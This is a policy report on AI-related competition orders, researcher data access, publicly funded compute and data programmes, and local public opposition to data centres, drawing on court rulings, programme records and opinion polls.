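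The Commission accepts that some risk remains after these steps and relies on contracts to reduce it. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other records, must not try to identify anyone, and must pass the audits. Google replied that a contract can't make identifiable data anonymous, and that nobody could reliably detect a breach. It also said its security team had taken less than two hours to link queries to named people under the Commission's April draft. The Commission revised the measures before adopting them, so the test doesn't show whether the final version is safe.

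Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, supported the general approach but asked for close monitoring of its practical effect and warned that it might not be sufficient elsewhere. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the board also called the click data highly unique. Combining technical and contractual protection seems reasonable for a small group of audited companies, but it is vulnerable to leaks because an audit can't retrieve data that someone has already copied.

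AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the European rules would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies and "endanger national security". The Commission lets Google reject applicants that are under EU sanctions or controlled by countries that pose serious cybersecurity risks. In the United States, Google warned of "enormous" incentives for mischief. Judge Mehta agreed that competitors should have to qualify again every year, and thought that an audit after the event might come too late. MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that Google also argued that having to supply adverts to any qualified competitor would make it harder for Google to detect advertising fraud.

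Google objects that competitors could copy the results of its algorithms without paying to develop them. Both authorities reply that Google keeps the algorithms themselves. The Commission adds that the seven-day delay and a five-year limit for each recipient encourage recipients to develop their own technology. These replies only partly answer the objection, because a list of which results Google showed for millions of queries, and in what order, would help competitors imitate its ranking. The Commission forbids systematic copying, but an auditor may struggle to distinguish such copying from ordinary learning.

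### Who checks Google

The Commission also had trouble obtaining the data it was regulating. In March 2025 it asked Google for a week of Irish search records so it could test the company's anonymisation. It got them in July, found inconsistencies, and received a new set in September. Without its power to demand information, it would have had to accept Google's account of why so much data had to be removed.

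The search company DuckDuckGo complains that the July decision requires outside audits of data recipients but not of Google, which reports its own costs and the effects of its own filters, according to *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026). Those figures help determine the price of the data and how much of it remains usable. DuckDuckGo would gain from a lower price, but an audit of both sides would be easy to justify after the failure of Google's first programme.

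Another difficulty was Google's contact with respondents to the public consultation. Google contacted more than 60 organisations and people about the draft, and at least 30 of them took part or wrote to the Commission, mostly with views close to Google's. At least 18 respondents had current or recent ties to the company, and Google confirmed paying several for taking part. The Commission says it judged each argument on its merits. It could describe the campaign only because it had the power to ask Google about it.

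Neither order lets the public inspect the search data. A university team that wanted to study whether Google's AI answers favour certain newspapers wouldn't qualify under either, because it doesn't run a search engine.

### AI assistants on phones and in WhatsApp

Under the Commission's second July decision, Android users must be able by July 2027 to wake a rival assistant by voice, as they can with "Hey Google", and let it carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a taxi. Walker objected that this would remove safeguards such as Google's vetting of outside assistants. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says the measures include protections for privacy and device security. Those protections matter more here than for search results, because someone who hijacked an assistant that can act inside a banking or messaging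 app could do a lot of damage.

The WhatsApp case concerns whether a platform may exclude rival assistants altogether. In October 2025 Meta, which owns the messaging service, changed its business terms to ban companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp from 15 January 2026. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

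In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp in Italy. The authority was already investigating how Meta had added Meta AI to the app, and it feared that competitors would suffer lasting harm before it could finish. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area the same month, and in February 2026 it said it intended to impose a similar temporary order. Meta answered that chatbots put a heavy load on a system it had built for businesses to talk to customers, and that people could reach the same assistants through app stores and websites.

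Meta then proposed to readmit rivals in Europe for a fee. A per-message fee can exclude a free chatbot almost as effectively as a ban, because a long conversation may contain dozens of messages. An authority that orders access therefore soon has to judge prices too, as the Commission did with search data.

These cases were quick by the standards of competition law, and they protect users' choice of assistant. They don't establish whether any of the assistants is safe or accurate. The Italian order would have restored a chatbot to WhatsApp regardless of its quality.

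### Publishers and Google's AI answers

Publishers depend on Google for readers but have had little control over how its AI uses their articles. Google uses the same crawler for ordinary search and AI Overviews, so a newspaper that blocks the crawler to keep its articles out of AI answers also disappears from search results.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gained the power to set rules for Google's search business in October 2025, when it gave the company "strategic market status". The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the separate Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI answers without leaving ordinary search. Google would also have to credit publishers properly and explain how it uses their material. The company said new controls must not make search fragmented or confusing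 for users.

Letting publishers opt out would change what material Google's AI can use, so this measure is closer to a data rule than the other competition measures are. It also doesn't require deciding whether the use infringes copyright. A small publisher may still be reluctant to opt out if its competitors stay in and get the links.

The CMA's fair ranking proposals go a little further towards oversight. Google would have to show the authority that it ranks results fairly, including in its AI features, and investigate complaints from businesses. Officials could learn how the AI features select sources, though the complaints would mostly come from companies that want to rank higher.

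### Cloud competition

In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of cloud platforms, which supply computing power, and found that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the British market, and fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. Customers had to pay fees to move their data out, and technical differences between providers made switching hard. The CMA also found that Microsoft charged other cloud companies more for software such as Windows Server, which made it costly to run that software on a competitor's cloud.

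British customers spent about £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) calculated that if weak competition raised prices by 5 percent, they would overpay by around £500 million a year. The calculation illustrates the scale of the problem but doesn't measure the actual overcharge. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon Web Services and Microsoft strategic market status.

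In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the DMA, although neither met the law's usual size thresholds. It aimed to finish both in about a year. A third investigation covers whether the DMA's rules suit cloud computing, since legislators wrote them largely with consumer platforms in mind. From January 2027, a separate EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud providers.

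Lower barriers to moving work between clouds would help AI developers bargain with their suppliers, which in Anthropic's case are also its investors and competitors. They could also make oversight of compute slightly harder, because a developer could more easily split a large training run among several clouds. A competition authority has no reason to consider this, and the agency that wants reports on large customers may not take part in the decision.

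### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to public oversight, because it opens platforms to people who don't compete with them. Researchers can ask the largest platforms and search engines directly for data that is already publicly accessible on their services, such as public posts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to get internal data if a regulator approves their application.

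An application for internal data goes through several steps:

1. The researcher applies to the national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, either at home or in the country where the platform has its EU base.
2. The coordinator in the platform's country checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the funding and can protect the data.
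3. The project must study "systemic risks" in the EU, which under the DSA include harm to elections, children and fundamental rights, and must need the data it requests.
4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, but only because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
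6. The researcher must publish the results free of charge.

Privacy is a serious objection here too, since internal data can include records about individuals. A coordinator can therefore require researchers to work in a secure environment where they can analyse the data but not take it away. The platform can object on the grounds of trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

Platforms have resisted even the simpler route of giving researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing this access. Two months earlier it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok imposed burdensome procedures on researchers and left them with partial or unreliable data.

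ChatGPT, as a designated search engine, is the first AI chatbot to come under these duties in its own right. From January 2027, a researcher could request data on which news sites ChatGPT cites when people in Germany and Poland ask about an election, and how those citations changed after an update. But OpenAI could dispute a request about conversations in which the model answered without searching, since the designation concerns search. Article 40 covers risks from the service, so it would be an indirect way to find out what text the model was trained on.

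A chatbot can also come under the DSA through the platform that contains it. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. The Commission could act without first classifying Grok because X was already a designated platform.

### Model-hosting sites

Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai decide which models are easy to find and set the conditions for downloading them, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

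The DSA requires hosting services of any size to give people in the EU a way to report illegal content. Model-hosting sites tend to be too small for its heavier duties to apply, such as independent audits and researcher access. Rules on harmful images also tend not to cover the models that make them. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The person shown can use the Act to have an image removed, but it gives her no similar claim against a model built to produce more.

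In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Of these models, 96 percent depicted women, and some needed as few as 20 pictures of the person. The researchers could do this work without anyone's permission because the sites list their models publicly.

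Civitai banned AI models made to generate likenesses of real people in May 2025 because payment companies, not a regulator, threatened to stop processing its customers' cards. Users moved many of the models elsewhere, and the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face that summer. The ban reduced access to the models through Civitai much more than it reduced their overall availability.

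In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom, saying it couldn't afford to comply with the Online Safety Act, which requires risk assessments and age checks. The block reduced casual access in Britain, but people could still get in by disguising their location. The regulator also lost a chance to supervise the company.

Hosting sites can also put conditions on access. Hugging Face lets publishers "gate" a model, so that users must share their contact details or wait for approval before they download it. The publisher usually decides whether to gate a model. A public authority could require gating for certain biological models, but the records would cover only the first download from that site.

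### What has changed so far

Competition orders have had few measured effects on AI. Search data sharing in Europe doesn't start until January 2027, and the American parties are still arguing over how to carry out the judgment. In Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google objects that the governments' proposed measures go beyond what the court ordered.

Google's share of European searches is still above 90 percent, according to the European Commission, more than two years after Google was first required to share data. This is weak evidence against data sharing in general, because Google's first programme gave rivals very little data they could use.

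## Programme records: publicly supplied compute and datasets

A competition order can make Google share an input it already holds. A government can also supply compute or data itself, and decide who gets it and on what terms. Supporters hope this will let more people build AI, and that the terms will give the public some influence over how they build it. The programmes' own records are much better evidence about whether more people can build AI than about whether the public gains that influence.

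### Who gets public compute

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs it, is making the programme permanent. CalCompute is a public cloud that California proposed in SB 53, the law that also contains the state's compute threshold. The EU's AI Factories combine supercomputers with free technical support. Isambard-AI is a supercomputer in Bristol. The IndiaAI Mission mostly pays private data centres to rent chips cheaply to approved users.

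| Programme | Public budget | Who may apply | How it allocates time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million over five years for operations, with machines funded separately | US-based researchers, teachers, public agencies and start-ups | Monthly peer review, for up to 12 months | Open publication, progress reports |
| CalCompute | None so far | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
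| EU AI Factories | €2.6 billion | Researchers, companies and public bodies in participating countries | Quick approval for small requests, peer review for large ones | Civilian use, final report |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | UK researchers and companies | Short form for small requests, competitions for large ones | UK-based work on the approved project |
| IndiaAI Mission | About ₹104 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years, 44 percent of it for compute | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Applications through an online portal | Approved project, part payment by most users |

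NAIRR's procedure is the best documented. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that a team submits a proposal of under three pages, and at least two reviewers judge whether the method is feasible and whether the team needs the chips. A committee with a representative from every supplier then matches approved projects to machines. Applicants receive a decision within three months. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* states that universities, non-profits, federal laboratories and tribal agencies can apply.

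NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners since 2024. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. These figures don't measure what recipients would have done without the help.

The $35 million pays for a new operations centre that will run NAIRR's portal, training and user support. It can't pay for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so the programme relies on supercomputers that NSF funds separately and on gifts from companies. Companies can stop giving, and Dahan and colleagues listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause" in January 2026. Voltage Park, a small cloud company, announced in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that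 it was giving one million hours on H100 chips. That is a large gift for a university team, but by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do the same work in about 35 minutes.

CalCompute has no chips yet. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, calls for a 14-member consortium to report by 1 January 2027 on costs, governance and how to choose users. The statute takes effect only once the legislature provides money, and the project dropped out of the state budget in May 2026. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the project, says the official consortium can't form until the project is funded. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026), an independent group therefore set up its own consortium with the state agency's approval. The independent consortium includes researchers from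 seven universities and still plans to report by January.

California's universities aren't waiting for CalCompute. UC Academic Senate (2026) minutes from April show the University of California's technology chiefs weighing CalCompute against a regional consortium with federal funding. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the state's community colleges have asked for $21 million to develop their own AI network, which they say would cost a "fraction" of commercial services. It also describes a new University of California deal to give students ChatGPT.

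Europe and Britain have large supercomputers in operation. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, lists 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller "antennas", though some factories are still waiting for their main computer. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, ranked among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026. Britain's Isambard-AI has been fully open since July 2025. India offered more than 38,000 chips by late 2025, at an average subsidised price of about ₹65 an hour per chip. That is less than half the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for its chips.

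### Public capacity on one scale

A comparison with private companies needs a common unit, and the H100 is convenient because JUPITER, Isambard-AI and several NAIRR machines use that chip or the closely related GH200. For the private side, Lee's 2025 estimate for Epoch AI put the largest single data centre at more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. Each such run takes about 2 × 10^25 operations, and one H100 at 40 percent of top speed performs about 10^21 operations in a month:

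20 × (2 × 10^25) ÷ 10^21 = 400,000 H100s

The last column below shows how long each system would need for a run of 10^26 operations if it did nothing else.

| System | Chips, counted as H100s | Share of the private site | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | 0 | 0% | Never |
| NAIRR's H100-class chips | 1,360 | 0.3% | Nearly 6 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 1.4% | 17 months |
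| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 6% | 4 months |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 | 10% | 11 weeks |
| Smallest planned EU gigafactory | 75,000 | 19% | 6 weeks |
| Largest private site, 2025 | 400,000 | 100% | 1 week |

The NAIRR figure is the total for five supercomputers that Dahan and colleagues list. Including older Nvidia chips would add roughly 400 to that total. The true capacity is lower than the figure in the table because other researchers share some of these machines. India's figure is the roughest because its chips differ in power and belong to many companies, so nobody could combine them for one run. Private sites have also grown since 2025.

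Public machines divide their time among many projects. Even if NAIRR's users had all 1,360 chips to themselves, 360 new projects a year would get an average of about 33,000 chip-hours each, while a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 70 million.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU plans to narrow the gap with up to seven AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists minimum sizes of 75,000 accelerators at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, for a total of 600,000. These chips will be newer than Nvidia's H100. If they matched its B200, the smallest site would have the computing power of about 170,000 H100s.

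Private consortia will raise the money for the gigafactories, which public authorities won't build or own. The EU and its member states will promise in advance to buy some of the computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) says the EU's purchases can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, or about €143 million a site. With matching national money, this would cover 6 or 7 percent of a site costing €4 billion to €5 billion. Another €4 billion depends on an EU budget that governments haven't agreed.

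The arrangement gives authorities a guaranteed share of each machine and the power to write conditions into the purchase contract. They have less influence over the rest of each machine. The tender allows global cloud companies to be "anchor customers", which reserve much of the early capacity, and exempts the services they run from some of the sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that these may be the same American companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. To address this, the tender requires bidders to present a "time-bound strategy" for attracting a wider range of European customers. Authorities could hold a consortium to such a plan only if the contract set dates and penalties.

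By early December 2026 the EU hadn't selected any AI gigafactory sites. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, because companies often submit large bids on the last day. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) later extended the deadline for one of the two lots to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to approve their share of the money. If the EU chooses winners soon after that, the sites should open in the second half of 2028.

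### Rules inside shared systems in India

India's approach to compute resembles its approach to digital payments. In the UPI payments network, every app must use the same message format and connect through a bank, and the customer must approve each payment with a PIN. Apps that can't meet these requirements can't join, and the system rejects payments that break its rules, so the operator doesn't have to pursue every unsafe app afterwards.

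Officials decide who gets chips through the IndiaAI compute portal. The Global Center on AI Governance argues that the portal narrows participation, because applicants need an institutional affiliation, a viable project plan and the skill to work within its technical terms. Venture-backed start-ups and established laboratories can meet these requirements more easily than a village cooperative would. Firms that want to join ONDC, a shared network for online shops, face similar technical hurdles.

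This argument is plausible, but the article gives no count of rejected or discouraged applicants. UPI provides some evidence. Its common standards let hundreds of banks and many apps take part, but two apps from large companies, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle more than 80 percent of its payments. In 2020 the operator announced a 30 percent limit on each app's share, but it later postponed the limit until the end of 2026.

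IndiaAI's largest awards are also concentrated. In 2025 the government gave one start-up, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s, about a tenth of all the chips on offer, for six months to build an Indian language model. Sarvam could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a single six-month run at 40 percent of the chips' top speed, more than the EU's upper threshold. Concentration may be the right choice if the aim is a competitive national model, since 4,096 chips divided among hundreds of teams would train only small ones. The programme addresses complaints about access through its price, which is well below what a small company would pay elsewhere. The Global Center accepts that large systems need standards to be reliable, and objects mainly to treating structured access as equal access.

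### Public and openly licensed data

A shortage of good public data limits what people can do with publicly supplied compute. Creative Commons reports that start-ups, researchers and governments at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in early 2026 all asked for "really good data", especially in languages that the web covers badly. Communities also feared that companies would take whatever they published and give nothing back. Creative Commons proposes "stewardship", in which an institution sets terms for reuse and represents the people who supply the data. The proposal doesn't yet specify who would enforce those terms.

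Some collections contain only text that anyone may legally reuse. Common Corpus, which the French company Pleias released in 2024, has about two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed material, equivalent to 13 percent of the amount of text used to train Llama 3.1 405B. EleutherAI released the Common Pile in 2025. Its developers trained two models with 7 billion parameters on this kind of text alone, and the models performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of that size, which took similar compute. Nobody has shown that such text is enough to train a frontier model. Open licences also give an authority almost no control, because they let everyone use the text for nearly any purpose.

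European data spaces, which are shared arrangements for exchanging data within a field such as health, farming or transport, have stricter conditions. Under the European Health Data Space, a researcher or company that wants patient records will need a permit from a public body. The permit holder will have to work on the records in a secure environment and can take out only anonymous results. The records can be used to train AI systems for medicine but not to set insurance premiums. Patients can opt out. Most of these rules won't apply until March 2029, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

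### A public data trust

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a national trust that would crawl the web, gather ratings from the people who label AI answers, and perhaps receive user data that platforms had to hand over. Commercial developers would pay for the data with a share of their revenue. The money would go into funds for artists and others whose work the models use, or for people who lose their jobs to AI. The trust could also make licences conditional on audits, or on limits to how fast customers can generate text.

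The paper does not specify what percentage of revenue developers would pay. At 1 percent, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay $500 million a year, a third of Anthropic's one-off settlement with authors.

The trust would need to know that developers used its data and nothing else. Chan and colleagues suggest three checks:

- Signatures: the trust hides secret pairs of prompts and answers in the dataset. A model trained on the data should give the secret answer when the trust enters the prompt.
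- Training records: the developer saves copies of the model throughout training. The trust repeats selected stretches and compares the results.
- Deployment: the cloud company confirms that the model it runs is the one the trust checked.

The paper leaves open whether any signature method meets all its requirements. Later experiments on planted documents are somewhat encouraging, because a few were enough to change a model. But a developer could train on the trust's data together with its own, and the signatures would still appear. The second check is meant to catch this, but repeating just 1 percent of a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 5 × 10^24 operations, which would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about a month.

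Developers would also need a reason to join. The paper suggests a legal requirement, a label similar to Fair Trade, or a better dataset than companies can collect themselves. A better dataset would have been a stronger incentive if American courts had made it risky to collect data without permission. Judge Alsup's ruling that training on books was fair use weakens this incentive, since a developer that can lawfully train on the books it buys has little reason to share revenue. Synthetic data weakens it further. The paper anticipated this and therefore urged governments to act early. It also proposes funding the trust partly from royalties, to keep it independent of companies and ministers who could capture it. But royalties would give the trust a financial interest in developers selling more.

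### Apertus

The Swiss model Apertus shows what happens when one public project combines compute, documented data and publication. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

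This is below the EU's upper threshold and about a sixth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. The run used up to 4,096 chips on Alps, the centre's public supercomputer, and took about six million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $12 million.

The Apertus team checked which websites were refusing AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed their pages, even from archives collected years earlier. This reduced the English text by about 8 percent and the non-English text by 4 percent. The team published its data sources and the code for preparing them, so a newspaper can look for its pages in the collection, which an illustrator can't do with Midjourney's documents. Apertus also had the highest transparency score in Blankvoort and colleagues' audit.

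Personal data was harder to deal with. The developers can't remove one person from the weights, so they offer a filter that deletes certain details from the model's answers and advise users to download a new version every six months. Anyone running a copy of the model can ignore this advice. The weights carry a permissive licence, and the universities have no practical way to control how people use them.

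In tests by Apertus's developers, the model was about level with Llama 3.1 70B, released a year earlier, on general language understanding, but weaker at mathematics and programming. Developers can therefore honour opt-outs, document a model fully and still produce a useful one. Apertus is weaker evidence of what attaching conditions to public compute can achieve, because its developers wanted to meet these standards anyway.

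### Whether supply brings oversight

Public programmes mostly exercise control when they choose projects. NAIRR's reviewers can reject a proposal, and a computing centre can close an account, as a cloud company can. After the award, the team must publish its results and report on progress. The requirements that Dahan and colleagues list don't include safety tests or a training-data summary. NSF's account of the pilot gives the number of projects and partners, but not how many teams broke the conditions or lost their allocation. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strictly NSF enforces the conditions.

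The leading developers don't need public compute. The public budgets in the first table total less than 1 percent of what Anthropic alone has committed to compute and infrastructure. NAIRR's records list OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers of models, not as applicants for chips. Conditions on public compute therefore affect universities and small companies rather than the developers that most worry people who want oversight of advanced AI.

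Public compute can contribute more by equipping the people who check AI developers. According to StateScoop, a November 2026 report by California's Government Operations Agency recommends using CalCompute for independent testing of advanced systems. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay outside verifiers would fund it. Britain already gives its AI Security Institute priority access to public supercomputers. Fairly small amounts of compute would help a lot with some questions. Each model in O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtering experiments would take about 21,000 H100-hours to train, so Voltage Park's gift of compute could train nearly 50 of them.

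Outsiders who want to test Claude or ChatGPT need access to the model as well as computing power. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) provides this access through the companies that make the models, which creates a conflict of interest. All the suppliers sit on the committee that assigns resources, so a company could learn that a university planned to look for flaws in its product. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask that private partners not see their applications, but teams that need a company's model can't. The National Science Foundation could fix this by having its own staff buy and assign the access.

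Public spending may also strengthen the companies that already dominate. All the H100-class chips in the capacity table come from Nvidia. The gigafactories' 600,000 accelerators would cost about $24 billion, at about $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, according to a notice published by CDE Almería.

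The programmes reply that users need the best chips now, and that they leave room for other suppliers. According to the same notice, part of the gigafactories' procurement may go to European start-ups. NAIRR offers experimental hardware from companies such as Cerebras and Groq, and India rents several makes of chip. A second very large European machine, Alice Recoque, will use AMD processors and is expected in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). These purchases give Nvidia's rivals some business but are too small to change the market much. California's statute deals with the cloud companies more directly by requiring CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with its own expert staff. The state would then decide who used the machines, but it would probably have to buy the chips from the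 same few firms.

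## Surveys and votes: public consent to data centres

The leading developers can do without public compute, but their data centres still need land, electricity and water. In the United States, city councils, utility commissions and state agencies mostly decide whether a site gets them. These bodies had their powers long before AI and use them to protect neighbours and utility customers.

### The permissions a site needs

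The details vary by state, but a large site typically needs most of these:

| Need | Who usually decides | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Land | City or county, through zoning and site permits | Maximum size, distance from homes, noise limits |
| Electricity | Utility and grid operator, with a state commission setting prices | Paying for grid upgrades, using less power at peak times |
| Water | Local water utility, sometimes a state agency | Daily limits, recycled cooling water, yearly reports |
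| Backup generators | State or regional air-quality agency | Limits on running hours and emissions |
| Tax breaks | State legislature, city or county | Job targets, financial guarantees |

Grid costs worry many residents, because a utility often recovers the cost of new lines from all its customers. If a utility with 500,000 customers spends $300 million on lines and a substation for a data centre, and the developer then cancels, the loss is $600 per customer. A utility commission can prevent this by making the developer pay in advance or provide a guarantee. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask regulators to charge it the full cost of new generation, transmission and grid upgrades, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026).

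A developer has to deal with many organizations at once. In an August letter to the governor of Texas, Ruddarraju (2026), who runs computing at OpenAI, promised to work with the legislature, the utility commission, the grid operator, local governments and utilities. Several of these can delay a project, but each mostly considers its own area, such as noise or electricity prices.

### Two cities

In June 2026, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, asked voters whether to ban all data centres, after months of controversy over one proposed at 1977 Saturn Avenue. The measure's stated aims were to protect air quality, drinking water and public health, and to avoid higher electricity and water rates. It passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). It was the state's first such ban (Baustin, 2026,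 *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*).

The measure amended the general plan, which a Californian city's zoning has to follow. Only another public vote can lift the ban, so the council can't bargain with developers or approve a data centre, even on excellent terms.

In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, which already had a large Vantage Data Centers project, voted on how the city could fund future development. Ballotpedia's *Local ballot measure elections in 2026* records that they voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voters' approval before the city creates a tax incremental district with a base value of at least $10 million or project costs above that amount. In such a district, a city pays for roads and pipes and recovers the money from the extra property tax that the development brings in. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center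 referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) reports that the vote restricted future projects, so it came too late to decide on the Vantage campus.

A petition is sometimes enough to get a data centre ordinance repealed. In Mason, Michigan, opponents submitted 700 signatures against an ordinance they considered too weak, and the council repealed it rather than hold a vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

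### Polls on local data centres

American polls in 2026 consistently found more opponents than supporters of a local data centre, but the margin varied widely. The table compares Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) and a Heatmap Pro poll reported in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

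| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March, 1,000 adults | A data centre "in your area" to support AI | 71% |
| University of Virginia | June, 3,200 adults | A new data centre "in your local area" to support AI | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July, 1,320 adult citizens | New data centres in their area | 61% |
| ITIF | August, 2,007 adults | A new data centre in their community | 46% |
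| Heatmap Pro | August, 2,045 registered voters | A new data centre near where they live | 75% |

The last two polls took place in the same week but differ by 29 points. One likely reason is that ITIF's poll made it easier to avoid taking a side. About 28 percent of its respondents neither supported nor opposed a data centre. Gallup offered only four answers, two for and two against, and almost everyone picked one. Annenberg, which offered a neutral answer, found 49 percent opposed in February and March, at about the time Gallup found 71 percent. The shares in favour were much closer, at 21 percent for Annenberg and 27 percent for Gallup.

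Trends within one poll are more reliable than comparisons between polls. Heatmap Pro has asked its question four times with the same wording, and opposition rose from 42 percent in August 2025 to 51 percent in February 2026, 70 percent in May and 75 percent in August.

Much of this opposition may be conditional. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by ARI, an advocacy group, asked 2,202 registered voters in July to choose among three positions. The largest group, 42 percent, said data centres bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Another 29 percent wanted communities to limit construction, and 14 percent wanted communities to support it. But the question was about data centres in general, and people may be less flexible about one near their home.

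The University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent said they would need more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million. That is under 2 percent of the $17 billion that Google plans to spend on one data centre in Wyoming, so compensation on this scale is conceivable. It would still leave up to half of the non-supporters unsatisfied, and people may ask for a different amount when the offer is real.

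Most respondents have little experience of data centres. Only 8 percent of Americans live near one, according to Fortune (2026), and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people say they know a lot about them. Polls can therefore show how people are likely to react to a proposal, but they are poor evidence of how data centres affect a town.

### Bills and water, or AI itself

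Gallup asked opponents to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned quality-of-life concerns such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including utility bills. Only 14 percent expressed negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

People cite AI more often when the question names it. When the University of Virginia listed five possible influences, including AI development, close to 80 percent of both supporters and opponents said all five had affected their judgement. People readily agree that a listed factor matters, so unprompted answers are probably a better guide to what they think about most.

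ITIF's poll, conducted by Public First, asked about building more data centres in America for different purposes. For banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42 percent were in favour and 24 percent against. For training AI models, 31 percent were in favour and 33 percent against. Public First concludes that developers face an argument about "how fast to move on AI" rather than ordinary resistance to a large building.

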